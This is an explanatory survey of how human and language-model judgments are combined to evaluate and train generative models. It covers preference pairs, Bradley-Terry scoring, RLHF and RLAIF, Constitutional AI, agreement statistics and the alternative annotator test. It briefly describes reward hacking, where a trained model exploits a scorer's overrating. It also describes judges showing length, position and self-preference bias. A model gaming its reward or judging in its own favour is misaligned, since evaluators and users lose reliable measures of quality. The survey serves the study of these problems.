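# Combining human and machine judgments to evaluate and train generative models

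## Two sources of judgment about generated outputs

A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, images or code, in response to an input. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chat assistants. Developers need a measure of output quality to compare versions of a model and to improve it. Most requests have no reference answer to check against, so developers rely on a judge to read the outputs and assess them. Until about 2022, the judge was usually a person. Now it is often another language model, which costs far less but makes errors of its own, and many developers use both.

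*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-generating model as a conditional probability distribution, P(y | x), which gives each possible output y a probability for a given input x. A language model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling at random from this distribution can produce many different answers to the same prompt, which a judge can compare.

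Pre-training, the first stage of training, only teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and notes on the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages known as post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs name the right president, so checking for his name would not distinguish them.

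Older automatic measures count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They miss paraphrases and differences in style, and they often agree poorly with human opinion. In mathematics and programming, a checker can sometimes verify the result, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such checks measure quality narrowly, leaving out tone, safety and general helpfulness.

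Developers collect judgments to estimate how often people prefer one model's outputs to another's, and to improve a model by training it on those judgments. Ouyang and colleagues, then working at OpenAI, did both with a single team of about 40 contractors. They trained InstructGPT on the contractors' rankings. When the contractors rated outputs on separate prompts, they preferred InstructGPT's to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

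The same flaw in the labels has different effects in evaluation and training. If a judge favours long answers, the final score in an evaluation shifts, while a model trained on those judgments learns to write longer answers. Training also pushes the model towards outputs that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that does well on average over old outputs can still do badly on the new ones. Liu and colleagues discuss this problem as reward hacking.

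### Labels, judges and reward models

The basic unit of most of this work is the preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt, shown together so that a judge can say which is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. That choice is a human label. It doesn't record why the participant preferred the answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious than the other.

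People can also give star ratings, write comments or mark errors, but comparisons became standard partly because people find them easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that comparisons were easier to give than absolute scores in some of its tasks. Choosing between two answers is also usually easier than writing an ideal one.

A machine label is a model's judgment of the same item, and a machine judge is a language model prompted or trained to give such judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three set-ups, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. The number of pairings to compare grows quickly with the number of models, and ten models already make 45. Scoring single answers avoids this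 problem, but the scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes.

Developers fit a reward model to existing labels, which can come from people, a machine judge or both. The reward model gives each output a single score, and developers then train the generative model to produce outputs that score higher.

Human and machine labels both contain errors. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which judges give the same verdict, and it was about 73% among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. Some of the disagreement comes from random errors, which favour neither side and cancel out over many items. Systematic errors favour one side, and collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't remove them. For example, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own list items. Two of the three language models they tried as judges, both now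 old, preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases.

### From verdicts to scores

To turn "this one is better" into numbers, researchers mostly use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and lets the chance of winning depend only on the gap between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

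Suppose a scores one point more than b. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer a to b 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The scores have no natural zero, because adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to another score.

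The same formula works for training and for studying. It scores outputs in training, but in studying it can also score whole models, as on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

The formula makes some strong assumptions. It gives each output one number, which rules out cycles in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a, and it treats all judges as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix for the latter, which multiplies the gap by a reliability figure for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better output 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time however obvious the choice, which caps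 any predicted probability at 95%.

### Training from preferences

InstructGPT's training is an example of the usual four-step procedure. Before the first step, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

1. Sample outputs. The current model answers each prompt several times, between four and nine times in this case.
2. Collect labels. A contractor ranks the answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs, so ranking yields many more comparisons per prompt than showing one pair would. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts here.
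3. Fit the reward model. For each pair the loss is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts that answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the average loss is as low as it will go.
4. Optimise the policy, which is the field's word for the language model in training. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

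People labelled the outputs of earlier models, so the reward model's scores become unreliable for outputs far from those. In the fourth step, developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score r and maximise the average of r − β log(p_new / p_start), where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the output. For an output that has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the starting model. They can also repeat the whole sequence with new comparisons of the improved model's outputs.

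Nobody labels anything during the fourth step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that even training on purely human labels is partly automated in this sense, because the policy's training signal comes from a model fitted to people's judgments.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges a known formula for the best policy under the penalised objective to express an output's reward as β log(p_new / p_start) plus a term that is the same for both outputs of a pair. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the shared term and gives the training loss.

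In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained agents on their preferences. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Other researchers applied the method to text, first for narrower tasks such as summaries, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022. ChatGPT, released late that year, made the method famous. In December 2022 Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a model to avoid harmful answers using machine labels instead of human ones. The following year Zheng and colleagues systematically studied language models as judges for evaluation, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared training on the two kinds of label and also tried taking rewards directly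 from a language model, without a separate reward model. Lambert now treats preference training as one part of post-training, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

### Four ways to combine them

The second step doesn't require a person, and neither does labeling outputs for an evaluation. Developers combine people and machines in four main ways, which differ in what work the person does.

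When machine labels replace human ones, people write the standard for judging items instead of judging the items themselves. Bai and colleagues wrote around ten principles in plain language, and a model applied one of them to choose the less harmful of two responses. People judged outputs only at the end, when crowdworkers compared the finished models. This approach saves the most human time, but because the training items have no human labels, a systematic error in the machine's judgments can go unnoticed until someone examines the result.

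In correction, people label a small share of the items that the machine has also labelled. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the machine differs from people and in which direction, so one can adjust for the difference across the rest. Because the human labels are used to measure the machine, the share should be a random sample or something statistically equivalent.

A third arrangement divides the items between people and the machine. Bai and colleagues divided them by subject, fitting one reward model to human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness. A finer version, routing, assigns each item separately and usually sends people the ones on which the machine looks unsure. The machine will have done worse on these items than on the rest, so using their human labels to correct its judgments overall, without adjusting for how the items were chosen, would overstate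 its error. Routing differs from active selection, which chooses which items to label at all. Christiano and colleagues selected the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that this made the results worse in some tasks.

The machine can also help the person judge, for instance by writing a critique or finding the passage that settles a factual claim. The person still gives every verdict, but the help can change how long each one takes or how accurate it is. Bai and colleagues hoped that people and machines together might supervise better than either alone, but warned that automating more of the process could obscure how decisions are made. An annotator who accepts a critique without checking it will record its mistakes as human labels.

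A project can use all four. For example, a team might want its assistant to write better summaries of long reports. People and a machine judge first label the same few hundred preference pairs, to check whether the judge agrees with people often enough to be useful. If it does, the judge labels tens of thousands of training pairs by itself, judging each pair twice with the order of the summaries swapped. Zheng and colleagues use this precaution and call a tie when the two verdicts conflict; the team sends those pairs to people instead. For some of these pairs, the choice depends on whether a figure in the summary appears in the report, so the machine finds the page and the annotator decides. The team then fits a reward model to all the labels and uses it to train the assistant.

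The team now turns from improving the model to studying it. It wants to know how often readers prefer the new summaries on fresh prompts, but the judge that supplied the training labels cannot measure this reliably on its own. If the judge favours longer summaries, training has probably made the summaries longer, and the judge will score that as an improvement. So people label a random sample of the fresh pairs, and the team uses their verdicts to correct the machine's verdicts on the rest. If readers clearly prefer the new model's summaries, the team uses its outputs in the next round of training. Because these outputs will differ from the summaries on which the team first checked the judge, the team has to check it again.

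## What it means for a machine judge to agree with people

Before a team relies on a machine judge, it usually measures how often the judge agrees with people. This rate can be high even when the judge is useless. Suppose people label 950 of 1,000 answers safe and 50 unsafe. A judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe answers.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

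κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both judges gave each verdict at their overall rates but ignored the items. In the safety example p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. Values from about 0.4 to 0.6 are commonly called "moderate" and those from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", but these labels are only a convention.

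### Equal kappa, unequal bias

Kappa measures how often two judges differ, and the direction in which they differ has little effect on it. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from models X and Y and prefer each model 500 times, and X's answer is always the longer one. Two machine judges each match 800 of the human labels. One judge's 200 errors are random, while the other's all favour the longer answer.

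| Judge | Picks X where people chose X | Picks X where people chose Y | Agreement | Kappa | Reported share for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Errors towards length | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 80% | 0.6 | 70% |

Chance agreement is 0.5 for both judges, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 for both. Yet the length-biased judge turns a tie into a clear win for X.

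Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula behind the last column. Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer X. Let q1 be the share of those pairs on which the judge also picks X, and q0 the share of the remaining pairs on which the judge also picks Y. The judge then reports

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

With random errors this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and with errors towards length it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Publishing q1 and q0 separately lets readers see the bias, which a single agreement figure hides. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving websites, reports a "moderate" kappa of 0.48 with the human majority. For anyone planning to count approved suggestions, the judge's false positive rate is more useful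 than the kappa. That rate was 0.43, meaning that the judge gave a positive verdict in 43% of the cases where people gave a negative one.

Random errors cancel here only because people split evenly. If people preferred X on 70% of pairs, then by the same formula the judge with random errors would prefer X on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. X would still be ahead, but its lead would shrink from 40 points to 24, and labelling more pairs wouldn't restore it.

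The bias towards length distorts the result only because X always writes more. If each model wrote the longer answer in half the pairs, the same judge's result would be 50%. A judge can therefore look unbiased on the pairs used to check it and fail on the next two models. Fiedler found that a judge's performance differed greatly between two models on biology exam questions with known answers. The sum q1 + q0 − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it graded answers by Gemma 3 12B.

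### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore often treat the level of agreement between people as a ceiling, and a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other looks better than a human judge.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, made this comparison famous in 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on six models' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of pairs, and two people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, these figures drop to 66% and 63%, and on the second part people agreed with each other about as often as with GPT-4. The choice of models mattered more than any of these gaps. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly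 100% for very unequal ones, so a test set made up mostly of unequal pairs will give almost any judge a high agreement rate.

Human agreement is a low benchmark because a machine judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose raters choose between two options, and each independently matches the majority on 85% of items. Two raters agree when both match it or both miss it, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. A judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a rater on 85% of items, which is more than ten points higher.

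More generally, a judge that matches the majority on a share m of items agrees with a rater on 0.15 + 0.7m of them, which exceeds 74.5% when m exceeds 85%. On these assumptions, a judge with "better than human agreement" therefore matches the majority more often than a single rater does. This is useful to know because the usual alternative is to hire a single rater. But the majority may still be wrong, and the judge's remaining errors may still do harm. A judge with m = 90% agrees with a rater on 78% of items, but if all its disagreements with the majority favoured the longer answer, it would still give X 60% in the even contest above.

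*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from MT-Bench and later work that well-prompted judges are at or above the human ceiling in subjective domains. It says MT-Bench compared GPT-4 and individual people with the human consensus, but Zheng and colleagues compared individuals with other individuals, which is an easier standard to meet.

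Many studies make the test even easier for the judge by comparing it with a majority vote while comparing people with each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that these two figures aren't comparable in its own results, because a majority vote contains less noise than one person's verdict. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing between pairs of arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, while a machine judge matched their majority 72% of the time. Reversing the arithmetic above implies that raters who agree on 56% of items each match the majority on about 67%, which puts the judge's lead at about 5 points rather than 16.

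The website study calculates that its judge reaches 67% of human agreement by dividing the judge's kappa with the majority, 0.48, by the experts' kappa with each other, 0.724. Under the same assumptions, with verdicts split evenly, an expert's kappa with the majority would be the square root of 0.724, or 0.85. Dividing the judge's kappa by 0.85 instead gives about 56%.

### The alternative annotator test

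A fairer comparison gives the machine and the person the same target. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) does this by leaving out one annotator at a time. At least three people label a random sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same verdict as the machine, and the share who gave the same verdict as the absent annotator.
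2. Find the proportion of items on which the machine's share is at least as high as the person's, and the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the machine's. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the machine's proportion is significantly greater than the person's minus an allowance, ε, which credits the machine for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts.
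4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some prompting method. On the MT-Bench votes, none of the six passed with a plain prompt. GPT-4o did at least as well as the absent expert on 77% of items, but that figure includes every tie. Even with the allowance of 0.2, GPT-4o didn't significantly beat any of the three experts. The sample was small, with about two labels per item, so these failures are weak evidence against the models, but they do show that the famous 85% establishes much less than it seems to.

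An allowance of 0.2 lets a machine pass the test while doing somewhat worse than the experts. Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the verdicts are categories, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score, so the test rewards conformity with the majority.

The original test needs the same few people to label all the items, which large annotation projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the machine's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. The machine passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, that the machine increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by 10% or more. In the paper's simulations, about 100 items were usually enough.

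Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations (35%) passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed with each other almost perfectly on it (alpha 0.90). High human agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine can do the task.

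Low human agreement causes the opposite problem. When people barely agree, replacing one of them with random answers barely lowers agreement, and Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random starts to pass the test once alpha falls below 0.1. They recommend running the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. Alpha was 0.01 for synthetic speech, 0.04 for video and 0.12 for images, though it reached 0.28 for MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between text answers.

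### Agreement by type of task

Machine judges agree with people most when the verdict leaves little room for opinion. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol grade whether models recalled the facts they were asked for, and compared its grades with those of three graduate annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a machine judge decide whether a response broke a specific written rule. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) sorted comments on student essays into seven types, such as praise or pointing out a mistake. Its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also passed the alternative annotator test.

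Other tasks depend more on the rater. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters compared replies in conversations about dementia care. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), they rated how strongly a response endorsed a restriction on a five-point scale. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared machine-generated research ideas and could declare ties.

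| Task | People with each other | Machine with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | not reported | 90–93%, κ 0.82–0.88 | *Blind Men and the Elephant* |
| Breaches of a written rule | 89%, κ 0.76 | 87%, κ 0.71 | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Type of essay feedback | κ 0.77 | κ 0.78 | Almousa and colleagues |
| Website improvements | κ 0.72 | κ 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5), with the majority | *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* |
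| Dementia-care replies | Fleiss' κ 0.52 | 81%, κ 0.64, with the majority | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
| Stance on human rights | 56%, κ 0.43 | 80% with one person, 62% with the other | *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* |
| Research ideas | 44% | 64–65% | *Distill, Debate, Discover* |
| Pairs of arguments | 56%, α 0.12 | 72%, with the majority | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |

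The rows use different scales and different numbers of options, so small gaps between them mean little. Exact agreement rates can also exaggerate disagreement. Two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners just 10% of the time, and in the other cases at least one of them called a tie. The two raters in the human-rights study were within one point of each other on 95% of responses. An average can also hide differences between raters. The judge in that study matched one rater 18 percentage points more often than the other, so it resembles one of these two people more than people in general.

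### Position bias and self-preference

Some systematic errors can be measured without human labels. To measure position bias, researchers show the judge the same pair of answers in both orders and count how often the verdict changes, and in which direction. Zheng and colleagues used pairs of very similar answers, which makes the test hard. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. Claude-v1 kept its verdict in only 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. Claude-v1 became more consistent when they renamed the assistants in the prompt, which suggested that its verdicts depended partly on the label "Assistant A".

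Those models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, but *Distill, Debate, Discover* still ran its judges in both orders in 2026. Showing each pair once in a random order requires half as many judgments. Position bias then favours neither model on average, but individual labels still contain the errors, which matters if the labels will be used for training. Scoring each answer in its own prompt avoids position bias, as in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach. Its review of earlier work describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

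Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to isolate. One measure compares how often a model's answers win when the model judges them and when people do. By that measure, GPT-4 favoured itself by 10% and Claude-v1 by 25%, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to settle the question. A model might rate its own answers highly because they are better, or because the style is familiar. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites studies in which the bias persisted after accounting for quality.

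In their own experiments, they asked GPT-4o to assign good and bad words to the names of rival models, and varied the identity it was given. Through OpenAI's API, with no instruction telling the model its name, its pairings favoured GPT over Claude 51% of the time, close to chance. Telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 91%, and telling it that it was Claude cut it to 0.4%. This shows that a name can sway a judgment, which is a good reason to hide which model wrote each answer. It doesn't show how much a judge favours its own unlabelled text, because the task contained no answers to grade.

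Researchers often guard against self-preference by choosing a judge from another company. That helps with this one bias, but a second machine's verdicts still aren't independent evidence. In the comparison of research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other 82% of the time, far more often than either agreed with people. The models may be less noisy than people, or they may share the same biases, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

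### The same person, asked twice

Agreement between people is ambiguous in a similar way. The raters who agree on 74.5% of pairs might all share the same preference on each pair, but choose the wrong answer 15% of the time through haste or tiredness. Or they might make no mistakes, with 15% of people sincerely preferring the other answer on each pair. Showing the same person the same pair a few weeks later would distinguish these cases. People who make mistakes at that rate would repeat their verdict 74.5% of the time, while people with settled tastes would always repeat it.

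The value of a machine judge depends on why people disagree. A judge that gives the majority verdict removes noise when raters disagree by mistake, as hiring more raters would, but it removes the minority's preferences when raters disagree because their tastes differ.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which implies that a person would repeat an obvious verdict about 90% of the time, but nobody had measured this. MT-Bench offers some indirect evidence. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those choices were probably slips or close calls. But reading an argument for only one side can also lead people to abandon a sound judgment, so 34% isn't a reliable estimate of how often they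 erred. A better test would show people the same pair again without comment and with the order of the answers swapped, since position can also influence people.

### Right answers and matters of taste

Counting every mismatch as the machine's error assumes that the human label is correct. We can check this assumption when a question has a right answer. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains small photographs with known categories, and the average person labelled 94% of them correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the replacement test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So on a task that people mostly get right, agreement with people is a good proxy for accuracy.

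Agreement with people stops being a good standard where people share a mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the machine shares with the raters. If raters reward an assertive tone, for instance, a judge with the same weakness will agree with them more often than one that checks the facts. An answer key is a better standard for questions with a correct answer, and a reference solution can also help the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

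Even when there is a written standard, people may apply a different one. In the drug-discovery study, the judge and the annotators disagreed on seven verdicts about completeness. In four of these, the judge withheld full marks because a table lacked a column, and in two of those four the annotator noted the missing column but still called the answer complete. The judge followed the wording, while the annotators considered whether the answer was useful. Whether either side was wrong depends on what "complete" should mean.

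On matters of taste, there is nothing to check beyond the person's preference. If someone prefers a warmer reply, a machine judge that picks the cooler one has mispredicted that preference but has made no mistake about the reply. Many preference pairs, like the two answers about South Africa's president, involve questions of both taste and fact.

Statistical methods often blur this distinction. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response, and object that common training methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method gives contested pairs less weight, but it also assumes a hidden "true preference" for each pair and scores every annotator's reliability by how well they match it. They present the true preference as a statistical device rather than an objective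 answer, but an annotator with steady but unusual tastes will still be scored as unreliable, just like a careless one.

A model can pass the replacement test on pooled ratings but fail it within a demographic group. Omar and colleagues found this with DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations by people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and levels of education. Four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed among Latinx raters.

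## Machine judgments in place of human ones

A team that trusts its machine judge can let it label all the training data, while people write the standard it applies. Developers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), as distinct from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people provide the labels. RLAIF usually has four steps.

1. A person writes principles or a rubric for comparing outputs.
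2. The model in training answers each prompt twice.
3. A machine judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rule, and chooses A or B. Developers often record the probability it gives to each letter, because this carries more information than the choice alone.
4. The verdicts train a reward model, as human labels would. In a shorter version without a reward model, the judge scores each output directly.

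Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.6. The loss for that pair is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.6, which requires a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6. If the label records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues made this approach well known in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method named after its written list of principles. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests.

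In the first stage, the assistant corrected its own answers. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it suggested an app. Bai and colleagues then prompted it to identify what was harmful in that reply, and prompted it again to rewrite the reply. In the new version, the assistant called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated this process four times for each user request, using one of 16 principles chosen at random each time. They then trained a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

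In the second stage, the resulting model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a separate model chose the less harmful answer according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 machine comparisons. The reward model learned from these and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking the judge to reason in writing before choosing. Its probabilities then moved close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. By the arithmetic above, no single label then implies a gap of more than 0.41.

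Crowdworkers conversed with the finished models and compared them about 8,000 times on harmlessness and 10,000 times on helpfulness. They found the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both qualities.

However, the two kinds of model had learned different standards. When Bai and colleagues collected the human labels, they asked workers for the more harmless answer, and workers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, they told workers to prefer an answer that explained the model's objections if both were equally harmless. Some of the human-label models' disadvantage therefore came from the old instructions. A team can change a written principle in minutes, but it would have to collect 100,000 human labels again to change the standard behind them.

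### RLAIF against RLHF

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison. They trained some models on human labels from existing datasets and others on machine labels for the same tasks, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. PaLM 2 Large produced the machine labels, and the trained models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The baseline was a small model trained only to imitate examples. People then ranked the outputs.

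| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-label model preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human-label model preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| Machine-label model preferred to human-label model | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two kinds of label was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each response separately and called 88% of the machine-label model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

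They also tested a version without a reward model, which they named direct RLAIF. The judge rates every new output from 1 to 10, so training doesn't rely on a reward model fitted to older outputs. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1, which the method rescales to lie between −1 and 1. With a small judge, people preferred the direct version's summaries to the ordinary version's 60% of the time. But the judge has to read every output produced during training, whereas in the ordinary version it only has to label a fixed set.

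In one test of direct RLAIF, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time. The gains therefore don't always depend on a stronger judge, although later work found that they often do. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted that many developers first trained a model to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. When they had models imitate GPT-4's answers instead, without any preference training, the results matched or beat the full procedure. This was despite using the same model to supply the training labels and judge the results, which should have favoured RLAIF. Sharma and colleagues warned against applying the result to human labels, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them.

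Machine labels can also improve one quality of a model's answers while worsening another. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which basic RLAIF made answers less harmful but sometimes less correct.

### Training hate-speech classifiers

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as replacements for human annotators in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments on political parties' accounts. Six crowdworkers and two language models, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes.

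The experiment had seven conditions. Six used either human or machine labels on up to 530 comments picked by active selection, up to 530 picked at random, or all 3,800 in the human-labelled training pool, with the same number of comments for both kinds of label. The seventh used machine labels on 24,774 comments. The correct answer for each test comment was the majority verdict of at least three people.

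The main measure was macro-F1. The F1 for a class combines precision, the share of flagged comments that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over both classes, so a classifier can't score well by passing every comment. The table gives the results for the larger training sets with four pre-trained classifiers.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Cost of labels |
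|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | $316 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | $4 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | $28 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 | own hardware |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | own hardware |

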